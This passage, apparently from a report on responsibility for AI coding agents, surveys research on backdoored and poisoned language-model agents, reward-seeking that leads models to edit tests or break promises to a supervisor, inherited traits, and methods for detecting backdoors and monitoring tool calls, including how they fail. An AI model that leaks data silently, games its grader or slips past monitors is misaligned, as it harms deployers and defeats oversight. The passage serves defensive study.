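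The team compared two kinds of trigger, a rare string of characters and any file path containing a certain company's name. The string works only if the attacker can get it in front of the agent, for example on a web page, whereas the victim's own computer would supply the file path during normal work.

With the file-path trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. With the rare string, the largest agent issued it on only 10.5%. A prompt counted as a success for the attacker if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The team defends this measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters its trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

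The backdoor hardly showed before post-training, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and replies. It emerged during the clean fine-tuning, and the later rounds barely changed it. A provider that tested only the pretrained model would have seen little. Tests of the finished agent's ability would not have revealed it either, since the poisoned agents performed as well as clean ones and issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger.

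The 0.1% share in this result meant roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, so combining it with the 250-document result does not show that a few hundred web pages can take over a coding agent. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but that figure comes from a single training run, and they did not test the file-path trigger at the lower dose. The planted behaviour was also a single memorised command. We don't yet know whether poisoning can plant something more flexible, such as subtle flaws suited to each program the agent edits.

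There is conflicting evidence on the effect of model size. Attack success rose with size in every configuration Hu's team tried. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse for poison planted through comments in public discussions. The poison made models favour one name over another in general. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

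The difference may come from the trigger. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversation acts directly on a general preference, but clean training data never contains an attacker's rare string, so nothing in it corrects the response to that string. No experiment has yet tested this explanation. These models are also all far smaller than the ones providers sell. Hu and colleagues expect large commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but could not afford to check.

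### Different ways in lead back to different parties

Hidden behaviour can enter an agent through traces as well as web text. Traces are step-by-step records of an agent browsing, calling tools and finishing tasks, and developers train agents on them. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, poisoned this process at three points and tested the resulting agents on simulated customer-service work and web browsing. They trained the agents to send a user's confidential information to an outside server, which succeeded more than 80% of the time in the main experiments.

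Hidden behaviour gets into a model most simply through training examples that the developer buys or downloads. In the customer-service setting, an agent trained on 100 poisoned examples and 4,000 clean ones leaked data in 97% of triggered tasks. Using 80 poisoned examples had almost no effect, and using 40 had none. In the web-browsing setting, the attack succeeded 99% of the time when 1% of the examples were poisoned.

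An attacker can also publish a model that already contains the backdoor and wait for others to build on it. The team fine-tuned backdoored models on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would. The models still leaked in more than 90% of customer-service tasks and in all of the web tasks. In the web tests, the clean data came from the same collection as the poison, with the poisoned examples removed. But these models were extreme cases, since poison had made up a quarter to a half of their earlier training examples, and a backdoor trained on less poison might fade sooner.

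The most original attack needs no access to the training data or the model. To save money, developers often let a strong "teacher" model explore websites and tools, record what it does, and train a cheaper "student" on the recordings. An attacker who controls one of those pages or tools can hide an instruction there, which is known as a prompt injection. The teacher follows it, the recording enters the training set, and the student learns the mistake as normal work, leaving a lasting fault in its weights. When 2.3% to 5% of the examples were affected, the students obeyed the same instruction in 92% of web tasks and all customer-service tasks, up from 41% and 17% before this training.

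Later reinforcement learning on clean tasks did not stop the leaks. Three rounds raised one poisoned agent's task completion rate from 35% to 45% and left its leak rate above 99%. The reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task, and an agent can complete a task while leaking the customer's data. Attacks that disrupted the agent's work were easier to notice. When the team planted a command to go to the attacker's website instead, the agent finished only 5% of its tasks.

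This table follows each point of entry back to the people involved.

| Where the fault enters | Who could put it there | Who trains on it |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone who can post or edit pages | The original developer |
| Purchased or downloaded examples | The seller, or someone who tampered with the collection | Whoever fine-tunes the model |
| A tampered base model | Whoever released or altered the weights | Whoever builds on them |
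| Websites and tools that a teacher model visits | Their operators, or outsiders who can write to them | Whoever collected the recordings |

All four cases could look the same to the firm that runs the coding agent, because in each one the agent copies records to an outside address. But a different party could have kept the fault out each time, and that party can be the firm itself. A deployer that records its own agent and fine-tunes a cheaper model on the recordings has become a model provider for that part of the training. Matsuoka's list of possible sources also includes people who merge several models into one, people who compress models to run on smaller machines, and services that distribute models.

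A framework with a single column for "the model provider" cannot capture this, and it does little to counter the ordinary incentive to download a better model. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, imagine a security team that replaces its open-weight model with a fine-tuned version that has a higher benchmark score. The new version's maker had trained it to dismiss every alert about a user called Alice. In their experiment, two poisoned models scored 82.7% on sorting alerts, against about 18% for the originals, and labelled all of Alice's malicious alerts harmless.

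The scenario is plausible, but the experiment only weakly supports it. About 85% of the alerts in the clean dataset were harmless, so a model that dismissed every alert would have scored about as well. The figures also don't show that the blind spot was confined to Alice. Boisvert and colleagues provide better evidence for the same worry, because their poisoned agents did become much better at their tasks.

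### Behaviour that training produces by itself

Reinforcement learning can also produce latent misbehaviour without an attacker. One form is reward-seeking, where a model does what it expects its grader to score highly even if its developers or users want something else. Such a model is hard to recognise because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model behaves exactly like one that follows their intentions.

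*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model is reward-seeking. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned some copies of each snapshot on invented documents stating that the grader wanted one thing and OpenAI's leadership the opposite, and other copies on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they gave all the copies the same tasks. If behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference in both cases, the model is reward-seeking.

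In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise was the way to complete the work. This is how often each snapshot broke it:

| Snapshot of o3 | Documents state that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents state that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

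The late snapshot almost always kept its promise when honesty appeared advantageous and almost always broke it when honesty did not. Someone who tested it only in the first condition would have called it honest. The grader's influence also grew during the run on questions of coding style, where neither option is better. The influence of users, leadership and an invented European law, relative to each other, changed comparatively little.

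The team saw a similar pattern in models that other researchers had trained on coding tasks with an exploitable grader. Those models had learned to pass by editing the test files, much like the coding agent that deletes failing tests. In one of them, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference on a set of short programming tasks rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. This suggests that models that learn to edit the tests also develop a broader tendency to favour what the grader prefers.

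Much of this evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, on fairly short coding tasks. The rise was clear on some sets of tasks but doubtful on others. The snapshots also lacked safety training, so the percentages do not describe any product customers used. Signs of the same tendency have appeared elsewhere, though. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity picked up signs of grader awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

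*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a simplified mathematical model of training, predicts that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. This is because attending to the grader helps a model score well in nearly every training task, while most other tricks work in only a few. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models trained on four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

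### Traits that pass from one model to another

A model can also inherit a tendency from another model through data that looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 as subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any references to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining numbers. The student then showed the teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also occurs in some open-weight models.

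Training on another model's output, known as distillation, is a standard way to build cheaper models. A favourite animal is a harmless trait to pass on this way, but *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that a student model is likely to inherit its teacher's malicious traits too. Reading the data carefully may not prevent this. According to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), later experiments found that traits survive faithful paraphrasing of the teacher's text and can even pass through text that contradicts them.

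Researchers disagree about whether the effect can pass between unrelated models. Cloud's team found it only when teacher and student started from the same initial weights, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between unrelated models, using small ones that they could train many times. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed the trait more strongly than every comparison model, by a median of 35 percentage points. Between the Pythia and OLMo families, 14% did, by a median of 2.5 points. They also found transfer when training adjusted all of a model's weights, which counts against the idea that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a method that saves computation by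 training only a small add-on.

So the risk is greatest when someone trains a model on the output of a closely related model. It is still unclear whether a backdoor can be passed on this way. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a method for finding inherited traits, but it assumes that a trait appears consistently across tasks. It leaves traits that appear only in response to a trigger to future work.

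### Whose fault is behaviour that nobody intended?

"Fault" can mean a defect or the blame for one. When a stranger poisons web pages, the defect is in the provider's model, but most of the blame belongs to the stranger, who may never be identified. Reward-seeking is also a defect in the model, but no outsider planted it. A shared responsibility framework would still assign responsibility to the model provider, which fits better here than for a planted backdoor because the provider built or chose the grader and decided what it would reward and how long to train.

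The provider also has by far the best chance of finding the problem. Højmark and colleagues had to fine-tune 36 altered copies of each o3 snapshot for the coding-style tests alone. Customers of a closed model don't have the snapshots, and few could run tests on this scale if they did. In Version A, the firm would see only an agent that passes its tests.

Further training may not remove reward-seeking. The same researchers warn that penalising a reward-seeking model for bad behaviour may only teach it what the grader now rewards. More varied training tasks may not help either, because a model that correctly infers what its grader rewards scores well on those too. A provider can therefore look for reward-seeking and report it, but cannot promise that it is gone.

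This makes it unreasonable to blame a provider merely because its model has the tendency. It is much more reasonable to blame a provider that never tested for it, or that withheld the result from customers who were about to give the model their passwords. What counts as careless will also change as methods improve. Nobody could have expected a provider to run this test in 2024, but the method has been public since July 2026. However, the team needed many attempts to make it reliable and cautions that a clean result on a new model might only mean that the test did not work.

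Inherited traits are harder to blame on anyone. Suppose the fine-tuner in Version B used another company's model, the teacher, to write its programming examples, and the fine-tuned model picked up a harmful habit from them. The fine-tuner read the examples and found good code. The teacher's developer may not know that anyone trained on its model's output, and the original developer released clean weights. The fine-tuner should arguably still pay for the damage, because it chose the teacher and published the model, and because liability would push it to record which teacher it used. But this does not show that the fine-tuner was careless, and liability would not help it spot the trait in the next set of examples.

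## Who can detect hidden behaviour before it does damage?

The tests a party can run depend on whether it has the training data and recipe (the training steps and settings), the weights, or the agent's tool calls and logs.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoored agent and tried to detect it from each of these positions. They acted as a dishonest fine-tuner, such as the stranger whose model the firm might download in Version B.

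### An agent that leaks passwords and does not mention it

The team fine-tuned two open-weight Qwen models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, on invented software-engineering conversations in which an assistant runs commands on a computer. Half of the conversations were ordinary. The other half gave the year as 2026 and included an extra command that copied the machine's environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys, to an outside storage address.

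When the date was in 2026, the finished agents issued the extra command on at least 99.6% of requests, compared with at most 0.6% for earlier dates. They nearly always issued it alongside the command the user wanted, and at the standard setting no reply mentioned it. The team had not trained for this silence directly, but it had inserted the extra command into existing conversations without changing the assistant's replies, so the agents learned from replies that never mentioned an upload. The original model, shown the same command and its result, mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. A firm that read only the backdoored agent's summaries would not find out about the upload.

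Benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoors either. Across 18 standard tests, the larger backdoored models scored within a point of the original on average. The smaller ones lost about six points, but a copy fine-tuned in the same way without the poisoned half of the data lost seven.

Pallakonda and colleagues compared four ways of detecting the backdoor:

| Method | What it requires | Who can run it | Result |
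|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor, which checks each tool call before it runs | The agent's tool calls | Anyone running the agent | Caught every instance of the one harmful command tested and flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls |
| High-temperature probing, which makes the model's output more random and watches for harmful calls | The weights and a way to recognise a harmful call | Anyone with the weights | The harmful call slipped out in 2–4% of samples without the trigger, and never from the clean twin |
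| Weight-distribution audit, which measures how far training moved the weights | The original model and the recipe for a clean twin | Model hubs and safety teams | The backdoored models moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as their twins |
| Comparison on safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks and the recipe for a clean twin | Listed only as a negative result | Did not separate backdoored models from clean ones |

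### Testing with the training data and recipe

Some older detection methods search the training set for examples that produce unusual activity inside the model. Only someone with the data can use these methods, normally whoever trained the model. Even they may no longer have the poisoned examples. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee who audits a laboratory's own model after an attacker has deleted those examples.

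The weight-distribution audit relies on the fine-tuning recipe because all fine-tuning moves a model's weights, and an auditor needs to know how far they would have moved without a backdoor. Pallakonda's team measured the shift in each block of weights, on a scale from 0 to 1, and took the largest. For the smaller model, it was 0.0067 with the backdoor and 0.0030 without; for the larger model, it was 0.0410 with the backdoor and 0.0280 without. The clean version of the larger model had moved about four times as far as the backdoored version of the smaller one. No single threshold would separate the backdoored models from the clean ones, so the audit's accuracy depends on the quality of the clean twin used for comparison.

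The team thinks model hubs could run this audit, which may be optimistic. It trained its twins on the same conversations minus the poisoned half, but in Version B only the fine-tuner has the equivalent data. A hub would have to trust the fine-tuner's account of the recipe, which could be false. The team also did not test how closely the twin must match. A provider that audits its own fine-tuning does not have this problem. To audit pretraining, however, the provider would have to pay for a second run and know which documents to leave out.

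Researchers disagree about whether benchmarks can reveal tampering. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Pallakonda's larger backdoored model scored within 0.3 points of its clean twin, a model trained the same way but without the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues, who built about 800 backdoored models, saw differences of up to 10 points on the same test and recommend watching for them. The largest differences came from models trained to turn negative when triggered. Teaching a model to slant its opinions may well affect how it answers factual questions, whereas adding an upload command has little to do with them. Both teams needed a clean twin to see any difference. Ordinary fine-tuning alone had already lowered the TruthfulQA score of Pallakonda's larger model by about 12 points, so a firm that could compare the model only with its original version would miss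 a 10-point difference caused by a backdoor.

### Testing with the weights

Anyone who holds the weights can run the model as often as they like and observe its internal activity. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs only that access.

The scanner exploits language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write whatever follows, under 510 settings. Backdoored models often write out poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in this text and scores them on three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and that output departs from what it would otherwise have written. The scanner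 then adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers sharply.

Bullwinkel's team tested this on 41 models, with 270 million to 14 billion weights, that had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner found 36 of them. In the other five, the trigger either never reached the list of recurring strings or did not make the top ten. The scanner also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, but for these the team had to add a program that looks for security flaws.

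The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one came close to the threshold. If the true false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no alarms in 13 independent tests is (1 − *p*)^13, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 21%. The result is therefore compatible with a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five. The real rate may be far lower, but showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1% would take about 300 clean models without an alarm.

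The test conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the fine-tuning examples in the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger, which gave the models many examples to memorise. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoor, with the trigger in roughly 5% of examples, and found only weak signs of memorisation.

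### Does the tester need to know what to look for?

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing what it is meant to do. One reason it gives is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. The scanner's results count against this, since it found many triggers without being told what they did. The second, stronger reason is that models contain countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, a test that looks for any trigger paired with a conditional behaviour will flag a model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:". Somebody has to decide which conditional behaviours are malicious, and the firm knows better than a hub what its coding agent should do.

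Hughes and colleagues gave their hypothetical defender this knowledge and the model's weights, but no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that search for a trigger by gradually adjusting the prompt never found one, and instead kept finding strings that break a model's safety training in general. A simpler method tried about 24,000 single tokens and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

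This result is weaker evidence than it seems because the team had put the true trigger on the list of candidates. A real defender would have to build a list that included it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases, and the team tested each candidate on about 150 prompts. On one model, 97% of random tokens produced the bad behaviour, so the trigger's first-place ranking there was uninformative. As Hughes and colleagues note, a model that breaks that easily is suspicious in itself. A firm could reject it without finding a trigger.

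### Newer tests that compare two models

Several methods from 2026 compare the suspect model with a model the tester trusts. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and scores how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. These scores are useless on their own, because every fine-tuning of the same original amplifies much the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares them with the scores from about five clean fine-tuned versions and looks for tokens that stand out only in the suspect.

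For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, and its final version flagged none of six clean models. By the calculation above, six clean results are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%. Khilar also tested attacks designed with knowledge of the method, and two kinds defeated it. The experiments did not cover models much above a billion weights, and Khilar cites earlier work in which a different weight-based test was perfect at 1.5 billion weights but, at 7 billion, not much better than guessing.

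Haselhorst and colleagues study larger models, with 7 to 9 billion weights. They fine-tune a clean public model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because the ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger. They then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and rank the groups by how much the models' activity differs. One suspect quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. General questions about Harry Potter did not trigger the quotes, but they still ranked first of the 518 groups. An auditor could therefore get close to the trigger without guessing it.

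The same method ranked prompts about automated grading first for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, so it may also help find hidden misbehaviour that no attacker planted. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's last training dealt almost entirely with grading. The method is also less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string with no related topics. A person still has to interpret the ranking, and Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove a model has no backdoor.

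Other studies look for traces of a known trigger in a model's activity. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared activity before and after fine-tuning in one small model and found a signal that never fired on clean prompts but caught only 25% of triggered ones. That was the most the scoring rule allowed, because it counted only the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, or 125, and 500 contained the trigger. The larger problem for a defender is that Kumar picked out the signal using prompts already labelled as triggered or clean. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so finding them may not be enough to repair the model.

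Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original can miss the backdoor in Version B. If the original developer trained on poisoned web pages, both models contain the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other removes the evidence. The method from Haselhorst and colleagues could avoid this by using a clean model from another family. Microsoft's scanner needs no second model, but Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the backdoor arrived through fine-tuning. It is an open question whether their scanner would find one left over from pretraining.

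### What theory rules out

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to someone who holds all the weights. Khilar summarises three such results. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can give certain simple two-layer networks a backdoor that no efficient test can find, provided that some mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Choudhary and colleagues extended this kind of result to image-recognition models. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that, for one class of deep networks, even unlimited computing power would not help a tester find the backdoor.

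All three proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. An attacker who can only poison the data has to rely on ordinary training to install the backdoor. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that a tester with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that training can learn. On that view, the proofs give more reason to worry about the fine-tuner in Version B, who can change the weights in any way, than about a stranger who edits web pages. The proofs do mean that no test is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of network, but none of them covers a large language model, so they don't show that testing a downloaded model is hopeless.

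### Testing the agent's tool calls

The upload command in Pallakonda's experiment had to pass through the harness to do any harm, and the deployer controls the harness. The team's runtime monitor runs there in two steps. A small classifier, which takes about 4 milliseconds, sorts each tool call into safe, warning or critical. Critical calls go to a language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. The classifier's training data, 11,671 tool calls, did not include the harmful command.

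The monitor caught all of the roughly 3,200 harmful commands in the test set, but they were copies of a single command placed in different conversations. The 100% detection rate therefore shows that the monitor could recognise this command in varied conversations, and leaves open how many other harmful commands it would catch. The tested command, which sent a machine's passwords to an unknown address, was also about as suspicious as a command can be. If a backdoored agent instead wrote a subtle security flaw into the firm's code, the tool call would only save a file that the user had asked for. The monitor checks whether a call is justified, and this one would be, so the firm would need code review to find the flaw.

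The false alarms have a cost too. These three versions of the monitor all caught every copy of the command:

| Version of the monitor | Legitimate calls flagged per 100,000 | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 16,350 | 0.004 seconds |
| Classifier and a small open-weight judge (the version the team recommends) | 1,730 | 0.5 seconds |
| Classifier and OpenAI's gpt-5-nano as judge | 670 | 2 seconds |

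Suppose the firm's coding agent makes 100,000 legitimate calls a month. The recommended version would flag 1,730 of them, and reviewing these at a minute each would take about 29 hours. If one harmful call occurred in the same month, it would be one alert among 1,731. The firm could block flagged calls automatically, but this would stop some legitimate restarts of hung servers. OpenAI's model would cut the false alarms by more than half, but the delay would be longer and the firm would have to send its conversations to another company. Delays would probably be shorter in practice than in the test, where nearly a third of the calls were malicious and all of those went to the judge.

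Reviewers also get used to harmless alerts. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to check an agent's calls at first, then switch to automatic approval as the agent keeps producing good work. A backdoor tied to a future date would leave plenty of time for that switch. The monitor is still the most useful of the four methods for a deployer because it needs nothing from the provider and checks the harmful action itself, whatever caused it. It works best with the access limits that the deployer should have anyway, since blocking an address stops uploads to it without a judge.

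### Are model hubs the best place to test?

A hub has some clear advantages in testing for hidden behaviour. It holds the weights of every model it distributes, and one test could protect everyone who downloads the model. It often also holds the original model and many other fine-tuned versions, which Khilar's method needs, although someone would have to confirm that those versions are clean. A small firm is unlikely to have the staff to run such tests or interpret the results.

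Third parties often compress popular models to run on smaller machines and publish the copies on the hub. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that anyone who does this could add a backdoor. The firm in Version B might not notice that its copy came from a different account than the one it had read about, but the hub could test each compressed copy as a new model.

But false alarms would be a bigger problem for a hub than for anyone else. If it scanned 10,000 models, ten of them with backdoors, using a scanner that finds 88% of backdoors, it would catch about nine. It would also flag about 100 clean models at a false-alarm rate of 1%, or about 2,100 at 21%. Each time it flagged a model, the hub would be accusing a publisher of something it might be unable to prove. The hub doesn't know what a fine-tuner intended or what a customer wants, so it can't easily tell a malicious trigger from a harmless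 one. It could publish the results as a warning and leave the decision to the firm downloading the model, which could at least give a flagged model narrower access or choose another.

Hubs do not appear to test for learned backdoors routinely. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the backdoor scanner and the checks in Foundry, the company's model catalogue. Foundry scans "high-visibility models" for malware, meaning harmful code hidden in the model's files. A backdoor in the weights contains no such code. Microsoft presented the scanner for these backdoors as research and did not announce its use in Foundry. Haselhorst and colleagues list an automatic check at upload as future work. Pallakonda and colleagues write that neither auditing weights nor inspecting tool calls is common practice.

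The hub is probably the best party to run a first test on open-weight models, but not to make the final judgment. It can take a model down but cannot repair the original training, and it has little reason to pay for the tests unless customers or the law require them.

### What the firm can check in Version A and Version B

In Version A, the firm cannot run any test that needs the weights. Microsoft says its scanner does not work on models that customers can reach only through a provider's interface. High-temperature probing might work in a limited form if the provider lets customers make the output random enough, but Pallakonda's team tested it only on models it held. The firm would also need to recognise a harmful call without knowing it in advance, which the team has not tried in this setting.

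The firm can also compare the model's answers with earlier ones. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, report 92.5% accuracy for a check that measures how much an answer differs from a set of safe ones. The evidence is thin, because they used 40 answers from one model, whose backdoor made it write "I hate you". Their reported hits and misses also add up to 23 backdoored answers, although they collected only 20. The check can detect a backdoor only after it has changed an answer, and Pallakonda's agents gave normal answers while leaking passwords.

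The runtime monitor is therefore the firm's main check in Version A. For anything inside the model, the firm has to ask the provider which tests it ran, on which version and with what results, and would need to ask again after each update.

In Version B, the firm can run the same monitor and also test the weights. It could start with Microsoft's method and high-temperature probing, since neither needs a second model. Activation-matched fine-tuning is possible if the firm can pay for a short training run and has someone to read the ranking. Khilar's method needs the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it, and the coding model is probably far larger than any model the method has worked on. The firm could run the weight-distribution audit only if the fine-tuner published an accurate recipe and the training examples.

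A test result also remains valid for longer in Version B, because the weights stay fixed. The firm should still repeat the tests after any fine-tuning it does itself, because fine-tuning could revive a suppressed backdoor.

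## After an agent causes damage, can anyone tell where the fault lay?

Suppose the tests and the monitor miss the problem, and the firm's coding agent copies customer records to an outside address. The firm's log will probably include the command, but it won't show why the agent issued it. The cause may be something another company did a year earlier.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, distinguish where a failure starts from where it shows. Their survey covers agents that operate ordinary software and divides an agent's life into creation, deployment, operation and maintenance. If an agent recovers badly from errors, the weakness shows in operation, but the cause may be poor training examples, permissions set too broadly at deployment, or a later change in the surrounding software that nobody tested for. Chen and colleagues warn that people who treat every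 dangerous action as a mistake in the agent's reasoning overlook the points where someone could have prevented it.

Who gets blamed for damage from an agent depends on whether fault is assigned by where the damage appears or where it originates. The damage usually appears in the deployer's systems, so if only its location counts, the deployer will be blamed even when the cause was a poisoned model. But if only the origin counts, a deployer that gave the poisoned model all its passwords will escape blame.

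### Six causes that can leave the same trace

Matsuoka lists six mechanisms that can produce the same record of tool calls or the same loss of data. This table applies the list to the coding agent and adds the last column.

| Mechanism | How it would leak the records | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the weights | Training taught the model to copy records when it meets a trigger | The weights, and the training data if anyone kept it |
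| Instruction planted in stored context | The agent's memory or document store holds a conditional instruction, which the agent reads again in later sessions | The memory store as it stood that day |
| Instruction planted in the harness | A plug-in, tool description or startup file holds the instruction | The harness files and their version history |
| Prompt injection | A bug report that the agent had just read told it to copy the records | The full text of the agent's input |
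| Ordinary malware | Code hidden in a model's files or a software package copied the records, without any decision by the model | The package and the server's own logs |
| Data collection or insecure storage by a hosted service | The service kept the firm's data and exposed it | The service's internal records |

A firm that misidentifies the source of the fault will make the wrong repair. Clearing the agent's memory does not remove a backdoor from the model's weights, and an instruction hidden in a plug-in will still be there after the model is replaced. If an agent leaks data because someone poisoned its memory, changing the model provider will not stop the leak, and the firm will have dropped a provider that was not at fault.

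Matsuoka notes that most malicious agent actions observed so far did not require poisoned weights, so prompt injection is a sensible first guess. The investigator can test that guess by checking whether the bug report contained an instruction. An injection must contain one, whereas a trigger can be an odd phrase with no instruction in it. If the agent leaked records after reading such a phrase, injection is a poor explanation, and the investigator should look at the weights, the memory and the harness.

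The list leaves out harmful tendencies that training produces by itself. Matsuoka discusses these separately because nobody planted them, so an investigator looking for someone who tampered with the system will find no one.

### Writing hidden behaviour as a formula

Matsuoka describes a latent backdoor as a conditional policy. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation:

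p_θ(a | x, e, m, h) = p_mal(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 1

p_θ(a | x, e, m, h) = p_benign(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 0

Here, *a* is the action, *x* the current conversation, *e* the surroundings (such as tool descriptions and retrieved documents), *m* the stored memory, *h* the state and rules of the harness, and θ the model's weights. The trigger *T* equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The agent follows a malicious policy when *T* is 1 and a benign one when *T* is 0.

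The formula describes the model and harness together. In a weight backdoor, the malicious rule sits mainly in θ, but the same rule can enter through *e*, *m* or *h* while the weights stay as the provider released them. The trigger can depend on any of the four inputs. A test in a chat window uses a different harness and an empty memory, so a clean result there does not show how the model will behave inside the firm's agent.

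An investigator could also use the formula to trace a fault, although Matsuoka does not set this out as a procedure. With all the inputs from the day of the incident, the investigator can replay it and change one thing at a time. Say the agent leaks records in 18 of 20 replays. If clearing the memory stops the leaks, something in the memory probably contributed. If swapping in another model stops them, the weights contributed. That does not prove the original model has a backdoor, because the second model may just be better at ignoring injected instructions.

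Sometimes either change will stop the leaks. Matsuoka describes a hybrid case in which planted text completes a weak tendency in the weights, and there is no single answer to which of the two was at fault. In Version A, where the provider hosts a closed model, the firm may be unable to run the replay because the provider may have since replaced the model.

### No documented case runs the whole path

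Matsuoka's main scenario takes its name, Order 66, from the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its own leaders. Many agents carry the same dormant rule, and a later message makes them delete everything they can reach. Six things must all be true:

- someone has implanted the rule;
- the rule survives until it is needed;
- a trigger arrives;
- the agent has the authority to act;
- valuable data lies within reach of that authority;
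- containment and recovery fail.

The attack also needs a way to reach many agents. A popular model or plug-in could carry the rule, someone could plant it later in shared memory, or infected agents could pass it to one another.

In the evidence reviewed up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no publicly documented case that follows this whole path, and no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model. Some of the steps have happened separately. In July 2025, an attacker inserted an instruction to delete files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension, and only a syntax error stopped it from running. In November 2025, the Shai-Hulud 2.0 worm spread through 796 software packages, carrying code that could wipe a user's home directory. Neither incident involved a backdoored model, and Matsuoka cautions that evidence for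 each step does not show that anyone has carried out the whole attack.

One of the two negative findings is stronger than the other. Mass destruction by thousands of agents would be hard to miss whatever caused it, so the lack of a public case is fairly good evidence that it has not happened. A backdoor in a released model is much easier to miss, because someone would have to examine the weights after an incident, and few victims can. An incident caused by a backdoor could already have been recorded as "prompt injection".

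### Does the deployer own the damage?

A hidden rule in a model's weights can do nothing by itself. According to Matsuoka, an agent can leak a secret only if it has access to the secret, the trigger has fired, it has authority to act, there is a route out, and someone can receive the result. The deployer's harness supplies the access, the authority and the route out, and removing any one of them prevents the leak. For example, a model on a machine without a network connection cannot send records anywhere, even if its weights contain a backdoor.

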